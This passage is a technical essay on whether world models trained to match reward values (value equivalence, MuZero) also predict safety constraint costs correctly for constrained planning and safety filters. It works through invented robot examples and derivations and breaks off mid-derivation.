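# Whether World Models That Match Reward Values Also Preserve Constraint Costs

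## World models, value equivalence and safety constraints

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to plan. They run the model forward on several possible actions, compare the predicted outcomes, and then act. An operator can also use a world model to check an action that another controller has proposed, and block the action if the predicted outcome is bad.

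No learned model of a rich environment is right about everything, so whoever trains one has to decide which errors to tolerate. Value equivalence is an influential approach from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It requires the model to predict the long-run reward of candidate behaviours correctly and allows errors in everything else. This is sensible when the program only has to collect reward. But safety requirements often concern a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, and a model trained this way may not predict that quantity well.

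### Values and Bellman updates

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state $s$, and the agent (the program or robot that makes the decisions) takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1.

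The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards from that state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and the action $k$ steps from now.

Nobody can add up an infinite sum directly, so planning methods compute values one step at a time. The Bellman update takes the immediate reward and adds the discounted expected value of the next state:

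$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Repeated updates starting from any $v$ converge to $v_\pi$, the only function that the update leaves unchanged.

Suppose a warehouse robot at a junction has a policy of always driving forward. Driving forward earns a reward of 1 and leads, with equal probability, to a loading bay worth 10 or an aisle worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the updated value of the junction is $1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6) = 8.2$.

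A world model in this setting consists of a predicted reward $\tilde r$ and a predicted transition probability $\tilde p$. A planner substitutes them for $r$ and $p$ in the same formula to get the model's version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The planner uses the predicted next states only to compute the average of $v$ over them.

### Constraints and safety filters

A Markov decision process has one number to maximise, and designers who want to limit harm as well commonly add a second. A cost function $c(s,a)$ charges for hazardous states or actions, and the cost value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of those charges. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it exactly as they build the reward value, with $c$ in place of $r$ and a discount factor of its own. A constrained Markov decision process then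 poses the problem

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the budget and both values are averages over the possible starting states. Suppose there are two policies to choose from. A fast one has reward value 10 and cost value 0.5, a slow one has 8 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.2. The slow policy is the answer. A planner that evaluates both inside a world model will reach that answer only if the model puts the two cost values on the correct sides of 0.2. (The survey lists six other common ways to write a safety constraint, some of which set a limit at every step, or demand certainty where this one accepts an average.)

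An engineer can also leave the planner unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the machine. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as a mechanism that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. It consists of a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention scheme that alters or replaces it, and a backup policy ("fallback" in the paper) that can keep the system out of failure. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the same division.

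The monitor has to look more than one step ahead, because a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is unsafe even before it hits anything. Model predictive shielding, one of the three designs that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares, uses the model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated system safely reaches a known safe set (standing still, say) within the prediction horizon, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The basic method assumes that the model is fully accurate.

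Hsu and colleagues point out that an engineer can design a safety filter without knowing the task, so the same filter can be used for many tasks. The information the filter requires from a model therefore need not be related to the task's reward.

### Training a model for its use

World models are traditionally fitted by maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model under which the recorded transitions are most probable. This amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, from the true distribution of next states to the predicted one. The method ignores what the model will be used for, so it penalises a driving model's errors about passing clouds by the same criterion as its errors about the road.

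The choice of training objective matters because a model with limited capacity can't represent the environment perfectly. It has to leave out some details, and likelihood doesn't measure which ones the planner needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximum likelihood can fail to select a model that is exactly right for planning, even when the model class contains one.

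A parallel line of work had started from the same complaint. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood-type fitting "an overkill". Their alternative, value-aware model learning, scores a model by its error in the expected value of the next state, and takes the worst case over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions that the planner might use:

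$$\sup_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \sum_{s'} \left[p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a)\right] V(s') \right|$$

The worst case is awkward to optimise, so a year later Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* replaced it with the value functions that the planner produces, one per iteration. It also points out that if every function in $\mathcal{F}$ is constant across states, every model has zero value error, however poor its likelihood. A good likelihood fit does limit value error, which is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value that $V$ takes. A close fit therefore gives accurate expectations for every bounded function of the state, including those unrelated to reward. Value-aware training deliberately gives up that breadth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as a model whose errors do not matter for the value, so which errors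 are acceptable depends on which value the trainer has in mind.

### Two definitions of value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turned the idea into an exact condition in 2020. Fix a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to these sets if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

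In the warehouse example, suppose a model wrongly predicts that driving forward from the junction always leads to a packing hall worth 8, when in fact the robot never ends up there. The model's update is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, the same as the environment's, so the model is value equivalent at the junction for this policy and this $v$. But for a function that assigns 1 to the packing hall and 0 to every other state, the environment's update is 1 and the model's is 1.9. The model is therefore not value equivalent if $\mathcal{V}$ includes that function.

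Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. Adding a linear combination of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ leaves the set unchanged. With all policies and all functions, the set contains only the perfect model, or is empty if the model class does not include the perfect model.

The definition leaves the user with the chore of choosing $\mathcal{V}$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, got rid of it. Since repeated updates converge on the policy's value function from any starting point, they compared the end points of the process and not the single steps. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

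$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

An equivalent test is to check, for each policy $\pi$ in the set, that one update using the model leaves the true $v_\pi$ unchanged.

Proper value equivalence is a much weaker requirement than matching every update of every function. Even when $\Pi$ contains all policies, many different models generally satisfy it, including models that omit any part of the state that doesn't affect reward values. Grimm and colleagues ran the optimal policy for a small four-room grid world in both the environment and one such model, starting from the same square. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the environment. Every policy still had the same value in both because the errors in the model's dynamics cancelled out.

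### What the planning guarantee covers

The central theorem of the 2021 paper is that if a model is properly value equivalent for all policies, then any policy that is optimal for reward in the model is also optimal for reward in the environment. This holds even if the model contains impossible moves.

An informal argument, independent of the paper's own proof, shows why. Let $\hat\pi$ be optimal in the model. Then $\tilde v_{\hat\pi}(s) \ge \tilde v_\pi(s)$ for every state $s$ and every other policy $\pi$. All of these values are the same in the model and the environment, so $v_{\hat\pi}(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$ as well, which means $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the environment.

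Agreement on all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in a given state, is a slightly weaker condition that is still sufficient. Dropping even one of these policies can break the guarantee, because if it is the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and the planner will choose a worse one. Grimm and colleagues prove the theorem only for exact agreement and leave approximation to future work. Every trained model is approximate, so in practice the theorem provides a target but does not certify any particular network.

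The more important limit for safety is that the theorem concerns a single reward. Each $v$ in the argument above is an expected sum of the same function $r$. If we replace $r$ with another quantity, the step that removes the tildes is no longer justified, because the theorem does not assume that the model agrees with the environment about that quantity.

### MuZero

The best-known system that fits this description is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero, the earlier program, had been given the rules. MuZero also set a new state of the art across 57 Atari games.

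MuZero's world model has three parts. An encoder turns past observations, such as the board or the screen, into a latent, the internal state from which the model makes all its predictions. A dynamics function takes a latent and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each latent. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search inside the model, mostly exploring the more promising sequences of actions.

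Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. The encoder processes the observations up to time $t$, and the dynamics function runs forward $K$ steps (five in the paper) on the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors of the predictions along the way:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(\hat r_k, r_k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(\hat v_k, z_k) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(\hat p_k, q_k)\,\right]$$

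plus a penalty on large network weights. A hat marks a prediction that the model makes after $k$ steps. The first term compares the predicted reward $\hat r_k$ with the observed reward $r_k$. The second compares the predicted value $\hat v_k$ with a target $z_k$, which in board games is the final result and in Atari is the sum of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The third compares the predicted policy $\hat p_k$ with the move probabilities $q_k$ that the tree search arrived at.

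The loss has no term that compares the latent with the true state of the environment, and none that requires the model to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because it drastically reduces what the model has to keep track of. If a feature of the screen never helps to predict a reward, a value or a move, the loss does not train the encoder to retain it.

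MuZero predates both formal definitions, and reading it as a value-equivalent model is partly an interpretation. Grimm and colleagues supported this interpretation in 2021 by showing that, for a simplified version of the algorithm and under a smoothness assumption, the squared proper value-equivalence error is at most a constant multiple of MuZero's expected loss. But this bound covers only the policy that generated the data, whereas the planning theorem requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies. MuZero's results in games are therefore good evidence that a condition weaker than the theorem's often works for reward.

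Models that predict by drawing random next states, unlike the original MuZero, have a further problem. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) put MuZero's loss and Farahmand's iterative loss into one family and proved that the sampled versions can be lower for a wrong model than for the right one. The warehouse numbers (again invented) show how this happens. The loss is the squared difference between the values of one real next state and one predicted next state. A perfect model draws a state worth 10 or 6 with equal probability, so it misses by 4 half the time and has an average loss of 8. A model that always predicts a state worth 9 misses by 1 or by 3 and has an average loss of 5. The perfect model has the higher loss because the variance of its own predictions adds to it. Voelcker and colleagues correct the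 model's loss by estimating that variance from several draws and subtracting it, and they recommend a separate, standard loss for the value function.

Suppose a developer trains such a model and, as the theory predicts, its reward values are correct and plans made in it earn as much reward as possible. Solving a constrained decision process also requires the cost value of each candidate policy, and a safety filter must determine whether a proposed action leads to failure. MuZero's loss has no term for either quantity, and the planning theorem doesn't cover either. Correct reward values might still determine both, in which case nobody would have to train for them separately.

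## Checking whether matching reward values also fixes the cost

Correct reward values do not determine the cost in general. A robot with a single decision to make is enough to show it. (The numbers in the examples below are invented.)

### Two roads and one hazard

A delivery robot at a junction chooses between two roads. The short road gives a reward of 1, but with probability 0.2 it ends in a hazardous state, such as a flooded underpass. The long road gives a reward of 0.9 and is always safe. The run ends after either road. The hazardous state has a cost of 1, the cost budget is 0.05, and the discount factor is 0.9.

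Reward alone favours the short road. The hazard comes one step after the decision, so the cost value of the short road is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.18$, more than three times the budget. The long road costs nothing. A planner with the true probabilities therefore has to send the robot down the long road, at least most of the time. (A policy that picks at random can take the short road in up to 0.05/0.18 of runs, or about 28%, which brings its reward value to about 0.928.)

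Suppose a world model is right about everything except the hazard's probability, which it sets to 0. Both possible endings of the short road have a reward value of 0, so moving probability from one to the other changes no reward value. A policy that takes the short road with probability $q$ has a reward value of $0.9 + 0.1q$ in both the environment and the model. The model is properly value equivalent for every policy, and the planning theorem holds, since the short road really is the best choice for reward. But the model's cost value for the short road is 0, while the true value is 0.18, so a planner that uses this model to maximise reward within the budget will take the short road every time.

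The error is in the model's transition probability. Its cost function matches the environment's, assigning 1 to the flooded underpass and 0 to everything else. Applying a perfect hazard detector to the predicted states does not help, because the model never predicts the state that the detector would flag. A safety filter that simulated the short road in this model would let the robot through for the same reason.

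The model can also overestimate the cost. Changing the hazard probability on either road to any value from 0 to 1 does not change the reward values, so the predicted cost of the short road can be anything from 0 to 0.9. If a model put the hazard at the end of both roads with probability 1, the planner would find no policy within the budget.

Some of these errors are harmless. If a robot has to commit to one road, the right choice depends only on whether the hazard's probability is above 0.05/0.9, about 0.056, so a model that puts it at 0.1 still leads to the right choice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation among plans, such as which of them are feasible. Changing the hazard's probability from 0.2 to 0 is decision-critical, and checking reward values does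 not reveal the error.

### The hazard as an irrelevant variable

The two-road model is a small case of a general result, Proposition 3 of *Proper Value Equivalence*. Write the state as a pair $(x, y)$, and suppose that $y$ makes no difference to the reward value of any policy in the chosen set:

$$v_\pi(x,y) = v_\pi(x) \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Grimm and colleagues then pick any one value $y_0$ and build a model that keeps the true rewards and the true probabilities of the next $x$, but always sets the next $y$ to $y_0$:

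$$\tilde p(x',y'\,|\,x,y,a) = \begin{cases} p(x'\,|\,x,y,a) & \text{if } y' = y_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This model has the right reward values because its Bellman update leaves the true $v_\pi$ unchanged, which makes $v_\pi$ the model's value function too. The model's Bellman update uses the average of $v_\pi$ over next states, and this average is correct because $v_\pi$ depends only on $x'$, whose probabilities are correct. The same construction works for every choice of $y_0$, so there are at least as many properly value-equivalent models as there are values of $y$.

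The paper calls $y$ a set of "superfluous features", such as the background of an image. That description is fair for a planner that only collects reward, but the premise requires only that reward values not depend on $y$, so $y$ can also include a hazard. In the two-road example, $x$ is the robot's position and $y$ records whether the hazard is present. Freezing $y$ at "clear" gives the model that fails to predict the flood, and freezing it at "flooded" gives the model that predicts a flood on both roads.

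The end of the proof is even closer to the safety problem. To show that the frozen model differs from the environment, Grimm and colleagues use a function whose update differs between the two. The function is 1 when $y \neq y_0$ and 0 otherwise. If $y_0$ is "clear", this function is the cost of the hazard.

The proposition establishes only that matching reward values does not rule out the frozen model. A trained network may well learn to model the hazard anyway, but limited capacity is a reason not to count on it. Grimm and colleagues regard a larger set of acceptable models as an advantage because a model of limited capacity is more likely to reach one, and a model that ignores how $y$ changes has less to represent. Wang and colleagues' survey makes a similar point about the model's internal state, though the argument is conceptual rather than experimental. A state that suffices for the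 task may not suffice for safety, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs in order to choose a safe action.

The premise is demanding because it covers policies that can observe $y$. Suppose a delivery worth 1 waits at the end of the short road, and one policy in the set makes the delivery if the road is clear but stops if it is flooded. From the junction, this policy is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 1.72$. Under the model with no hazard, its value would be $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, which is wrong, and only the true hazard probability gives 1.72. A policy that makes the delivery in either case is worth 1.9 whatever the hazard probability is, so matching its value doesn't restrict that probability.

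Taken literally, the premise often fails when the set contains all policies. If any decision that affects reward remains after the hazard, some policy will decide differently depending on whether the hazard occurred, and its reward value will depend on $y$. The premise holds in the original two-road example because no reward is left to collect after the hazard. But nobody trains a large model on all policies (the bound for MuZero covers just one), and training purely for reward doesn't encourage a policy to react to a hazard unless reacting increases its reward. So whether the hazard is free or partly fixed depends on which policies the developer includes.

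### Hazards that also lower the reward

An engineer might reply that real hazards usually affect reward too. A robot that crashes does not deliver its parcel, so a model that accurately predicts the value of deliveries should also have to predict crashes accurately.

This is partly true. Reward does constrain the model in such cases, but only through an average over outcomes, and a harmless outcome of equal value can replace the hazard without changing that average. Suppose an action leads to the goal, worth 10, with probability 0.9, to a harmless stall, worth 0, with probability 0.08, and to a collision, also worth 0, with probability 0.02. The expected value of the next state is 9. A model restricted to these three outcomes must give the goal a probability of 0.9 to match that value, but it can divide the remaining 0.1 between stall and collision in any way, so its probability of a collision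 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, which is five times the true figure.

Current planners use this freedom deliberately. *VPFlow* (2026) presents a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data. The method treats two states as equivalent for a goal if that goal's value function gives them the same value. This allows a wider range of models to work, which is useful when the model is imperfect. A stall and a collision are therefore equivalent if both have the same value for the goal.

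The designer can respond by putting the collision into the reward. Let it be worth −100 while the other outcomes stay the same. The expected value of the next state is now $0.9 \times 10 + 0.08 \times 0 - 0.02 \times 100 = 7$. If the model's probabilities for goal, stall and collision are $g$, $s$ and $c$, they have to satisfy

$$10g - 100c = 7, \qquad g + s + c = 1$$

These are two equations in three unknowns. Solving them for $g$ and $s$ gives $g = 0.7 + 10c$ and $s = 0.3 - 11c$. Since $s$ cannot be negative, $c$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3/11, or about 0.027.

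| | Goal (10) | Stall (0) | Collision (−100) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 7 |
| Model with no collisions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 7 |
| Model with no stalls | 0.973 | 0 | 0.027 | 7 |

The model with no collisions offsets the missing penalty by predicting far more stalls. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the action's true cost value is $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$, which exceeds the budget. Under this model, however, the action appears to stay within the budget.

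The penalty limits how far the model can overstate collisions, but not how far it can understate them, which is usually the worse error for a safety constraint. A model can leave out collisions whenever some mix of harmless outcomes has the same expected value as the true mix. Here the harmless outcomes are worth 0 and 10, so a model without collisions can match any expected value between 0 and 10. The penalty would have to exceed 450 to push the expected value below 0 and rule out a collision probability of 0. At that point the action is worth less than a guaranteed stall, so a planner that could stall would avoid the action on reward grounds anyway. Even with a penalty of 1,000, matching one value function still allows collision probabilities from 0.011 to about 0.021.

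Matching a second value function is more effective than increasing the penalty. Suppose the model must also be correct for a policy that takes the same action here but can restart after a stall, so that the three outcomes are worth 10, 4 and −100. The true expected value under this policy is $9 + 0.32 - 2 = 7.32$. Substituting the expressions for $g$ and $s$ gives $8.2 - 44c = 7.32$, so the two value functions together fix the collision probability at $c = 0.02$.

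### A test for a given cost

The restarting policy helped because the two value functions and a constant can be combined to reproduce the cost. This suggests a general test based on Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues, which states that a model that matches certain functions also matches their linear combinations. The derivation below extends that result from reward to cost, which the paper does not discuss.

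Fix a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the model matches the updates of the functions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ under that policy. Suppose also that its immediate rewards and immediate costs are correct. With the rewards correct, the averages over next states must agree as well:

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[v_i(S')\,|\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[v_i(S')\,|\,s] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } i$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average under the model's probabilities. A constant has the same average under any probabilities, so the model gets constants right for free. Averages are also linear. The model therefore has the correct average for any function of the form

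$$f(s) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_1(s) + \cdots + \beta_k v_k(s)$$

Let $C$ be the true cost value of $\pi$, and suppose $C$ has this form. In the environment, $C$ equals the immediate cost plus the discounted average of $C$ over next states. The model matches the environment on both the immediate cost and this average, so $C$ also satisfies the model's version of the equation. That equation has only one solution, so the model's cost value for $\pi$ is $C$.

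The test is whether the cost value is a linear combination of the matched functions and a constant. If it is, matching the reward values also fixes the cost. A quick way to find failures is to look for two states with the same value under every matched function but different cost values, since no linear combination can separate them. The two endings of the short road fail in this way, as do the stall and the collision when both have value 0. With the collision at −100, the goal, stall and collision have values 10, 0 and −100 and costs 0, 0 and 1. This case also fails, although all three values differ, because a formula $\beta_0 + \beta_1 v$ that gives 0 for both the goal and the stall must give 0 everywhere.

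The condition that immediate rewards be correct matters here, because the last step of the 2020 proof moves the weights outside the Bellman update, which works only if those rewards are correct or the weights add up to 1. Without that condition, a model can offset a wrong transition with a wrong reward. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues describe an environment that steps through a ring of states in order, and a "false ring" in which every state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)$ times its true value, so every reward value is correct. If the third state were hazardous, a robot starting in the first would never reach it in the false ring.

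A model that is only properly value equivalent matches each policy's value function under that policy, but not necessarily under every other policy. At a given state and action, the "matched functions" are therefore the reward values of the policies in the set that take that action there. This is why the restarting policy had to take the same action as the original one. The linear relation must also hold over every state the model can predict, including states that cannot actually come next, because value equivalence does not rule those out.

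If the test fails, a trained model that matches the reward values may still be wrong about the cost, though it isn't necessarily wrong. When the states involved all have some chance of coming next, a model that matches the reward values but gets the cost wrong is certain to exist, because one can shift a little probability among those states in a way that changes the cost but keeps every matched average the same.

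### Approximate matches

A trained model matches its functions only approximately, and a cost value may only be close to a linear combination of them. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) shows how errors carry over from one set of functions to another. For linear combinations whose weights sum to 1, the error grows by at most a factor equal to the sum of the absolute weights. A function outside the matched set has an extra error proportional to its distance from the set.

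Their results concern planning for reward, but the same reasoning gives a bound for the cost (an adaptation, not a result in the paper). Assume that immediate rewards and costs are correct and that both use the discount $\gamma$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the model's update of any matched function. Let $b$ be the sum of the absolute weights $|\beta_1| + \cdots + |\beta_k|$, and let $d$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the cost value and the linear combination. Then the error in the cost value is at most

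$$\frac{b\,\varepsilon + 2\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

The division by $1-\gamma$ allows for the same error at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it multiplies the numerator by ten.

For the flooded road, the best available match is a constant of 0.5, halfway between the costs of the two endings, so $d = 0.5$. Even with perfect reward values ($\varepsilon = 0$) and only one step, the numerator is 0.9, which is too large to be useful when the budget is 0.05.

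A cost that passes the exact test can still be predicted badly if its weights are large and the model's values are slightly wrong. In the collision example, the cost equals $1/11$ plus $3/220$ of the first value function minus $1/44$ of the second. The absolute weights add up to about 0.036, so if the model's expected values are each off by 0.1, its collision probability is off by at most 0.0036. If the restarting policy gained only 0.1 from a stall instead of 4, the two value functions would be almost the same, and the weights needed to tell stalls from collisions would add up to about 1.8. The same error of 0.1 could then make the collision probability wrong by up to 0.18, nine times its true value. A developer who runs the test should therefore check the size of the weights as well as whether a solution exists.

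### Which hazards tend to pass

The safest case is a cost that is the reward in another form. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 in every step that it runs and 0 in every step that it is broken, and the cost is 1 per broken step. The immediate cost is always 1 minus the reward, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the cost value of any policy is 10 minus its reward value. A model that matches the reward values therefore also matches the cost values. The formula no longer holds if the machine can get a reward of 0 without being broken, for example by stopping to recharge at zero cost.

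A hazard also tends to pass the check when it has few harmless alternatives. If an action can lead only to a goal or a collision, and the two have different reward values, the average value determines the probability of each. Each additional harmless outcome adds an unknown probability, and the model must match another independent value function to determine it. Matched policies tend to provide these functions when they respond to the hazard in different ways, as in the delivery and restarting examples.

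How many functions a real system matches is partly a matter of interpretation. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues offered a list, which they called a conjecture that ignores many details. They listed a single value function for several systems but many functions for MuZero, because it represents a value as probabilities across a row of numerical bins and also predicts the probability of each move. On that reading, a collision worth −100 has its own bin, and the model has to predict that bin's probability correctly. A hazard that changes the policy's next move would affect the move probabilities. But the model would still not have to distinguish a collision from a stall if both were worth the same and were followed by the same moves.

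Matching reward values most clearly fails to fix a hazard's cost when the hazard comes after the last reward, or when it harms someone or something the task does not involve. For example, a robot can scratch a parked car or frighten a pedestrian and still arrive on time. It is doubtful that matching fixes the cost of hazards that only cause a delay, because harmless delays are common and have similar reward values. The same doubt applies to rare hazards with a heavy penalty, because a model can account for the lost value with more frequent minor setbacks.

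The test is also likely to fail for some of the constraints that people actually write. A designer who trusted the reward to keep the robot away from a hazard would have little need for a separate cost and budget, so costs probably cover mostly the hazards that reward tracks badly. If the test fails, or if nobody can work out the cost value well enough to run it, the developer can train the model on the cost directly. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) does this by adding predictions of cost and cost value to a value-equivalent model.

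## Requiring the model to match costs as well as rewards

If matching the reward values does not fix the cost, the developer can add the cost to the requirement. Suppose there are $k$ costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$, such as collisions and spills, each with its own budget $\xi_i$. Call a model jointly equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_r^{\,\pi} = v_r^{\,\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde v_{c_i}^{\,\pi} = v_{c_i}^{\,\pi} \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } i = 1, \dots, k$$

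From here on, the reward and the costs share one discount factor $\gamma$. The one-step test for proper value equivalence also applies to costs. One update with the model's costs and transitions must leave each true cost value unchanged.

In the two-road problem, requiring the model to match costs rules out the model that never predicts the flood, because with a correct cost function, only a hazard probability of 0.2 gives the short road its true cost value of 0.18. But a model could instead assign a cost of 0.18 to choosing the short road at the junction and still never predict a flood. This model would be jointly equivalent, and a planner that compares cost values would do just as well with it. A safety filter using it would still miss the flood, so joint equivalence is the right requirement only when the constraint is on cost values.

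### Why the constrained optimum carries over

The planning guarantee takes a few lines to prove. (Grimm and colleagues treat reward alone, so this argument is an extension of theirs.) Let $\Pi$ contain every stationary policy, that is, every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The cost values agree in every state, so their averages over the starting states agree as well:

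$$\tilde V_{c_i}^{\pi} \le \xi_i \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad V_{c_i}^{\pi} \le \xi_i$$

A policy therefore meets the budgets in the model exactly when it meets them in the environment. The feasible policies also have the same reward values in both, so a planner working in the model finds the same constrained optimum as one working in the environment. If the environment has no feasible policy, the model has none either.

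*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that an optimal stationary policy exists under standard continuity and compactness conditions, so considering only stationary policies does not exclude a better one. The argument also works for a smaller set of policies, as long as the planner chooses only from that set.

### Policies that randomise

For reward alone, it was enough to match the deterministic policies because one of them is always optimal, but this may not be true when there is a budget. In the two-road problem, the best feasible policy takes the short road in about 28% of runs, and no deterministic policy within the budget earns as much reward. The same 2018 paper notes that deterministic policies are in general not sufficient for constrained problems, which it attributes to a 1972 paper by Frid.

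The randomisation can be quite limited. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) credits Feinberg and Rothblum with showing that a transient decision problem with $W$ constraints has an optimal solution that picks one of $W+1$ deterministic policies at random at the start. Each policy differs from the next in a single state. With one constraint and two roads, the two policies are "always short" and "always long".

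Matching the values of the deterministic policies is enough if the robot draws one policy at the start and keeps to it for the whole run, because the value of the draw is a weighted average of deterministic values, and the model has all of those right. Many solvers instead return a stationary policy, which draws a new action at every visit to a state. The linear programme in Saldi's *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) first finds the discounted share of time that the optimal solution spends on each state and action, then divides by the state's share to get action probabilities. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gets its optimal policy by mixing $N+1$ sets of such shares for $N$ constraints. The shares depend on the dynamics, which a model can have wrong while matching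 the value of every deterministic policy.

Grimm and colleagues prove this last point in Proposition 5 of *Proper Value Equivalence*, using an example with three states and two actions. Their model differs from the environment only in where one action leads from the middle state. A deterministic policy that takes this action there has the same values in the model and the environment. But a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 in every state can go back and forth between the states, and its values differ.

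The same idea causes serious problems once there is a budget. In an invented example, a robot stands at the doorway of a room with a parcel worth 1 and a hazard with a cost of 1. It can wait or go forward into the room, which ends the run. In the environment, waiting leaves it at the doorway. In the model, waiting moves it back into a corridor, where going forward returns it to the doorway and waiting keeps it in the corridor. In both the model and the environment, a deterministic policy either enters the room at once from the doorway or never enters it. The model therefore gives the correct reward and cost values for every deterministic policy.

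With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 0.75, one optimal policy in the model goes forward from the doorway with probability 5/6 and always waits in the corridor. Its cost value there is $0.9 \times 5/6 = 0.75$. In the real environment, a robot that waits is still at the doorway and draws again, so its cost value $C$ satisfies

$$C = 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times C$$

which gives $C \approx 0.88$, well over the budget. If the robot instead drew once at the start, entering with probability 5/6 and otherwise waiting for good, its cost value would be 0.75 in both.

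A developer who matches only deterministic policies has to either draw a policy once per run or stop randomising and accept the lower reward (0.9 instead of 0.928 on the two roads). A developer who does neither needs to include the randomised policies in $\Pi$.

When the policy is drawn once per run, the budget holds before the draw but may not hold after it. The robot's 1 in 6 chance of staying out of the room may not matter to someone standing in it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies problems in which the constraint has to hold again from every history the policy can reach. In these problems, randomising has no benefit. If an optimal policy randomises after some history, it can be split into several policies that each fix one action there. The histories that follow different actions don't overlap, so each of these policies has to satisfy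 the constraint by itself. The one with the most reward is at least as good as the mixture and can replace it. Repeating this step gives a deterministic optimal policy, although its actions may depend on the whole history.

### Matching a single penalised reward

It is tempting to avoid the second value function by subtracting the cost from the reward. Wachi and colleagues give the identity that makes this possible when the discount factors are equal. Written with a minus sign, it is

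$$V^{\pi}_{r - \lambda c} = V^{\pi}_r - \lambda V^{\pi}_c$$

The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. Lagrangian methods, a standard family of algorithms for constrained problems, look for a $\lambda$ at which the best policy for the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ also respects the budget. A developer could therefore train an ordinary value-equivalent model on the penalised reward and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

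Errors in the reward and the cost can then cancel. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the short road has a penalised value of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.91$. A model that predicts no flood and a reward of 0.91 for the short road matches this value and the penalised value of every other policy. A constrained planner that uses the model's reward and cost separately will take the short road every time and exceed the budget, because that road appears to earn more than the long one at no cost.

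Matching the penalised values for two different multipliers removes this freedom. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the values of the same policy under $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward:

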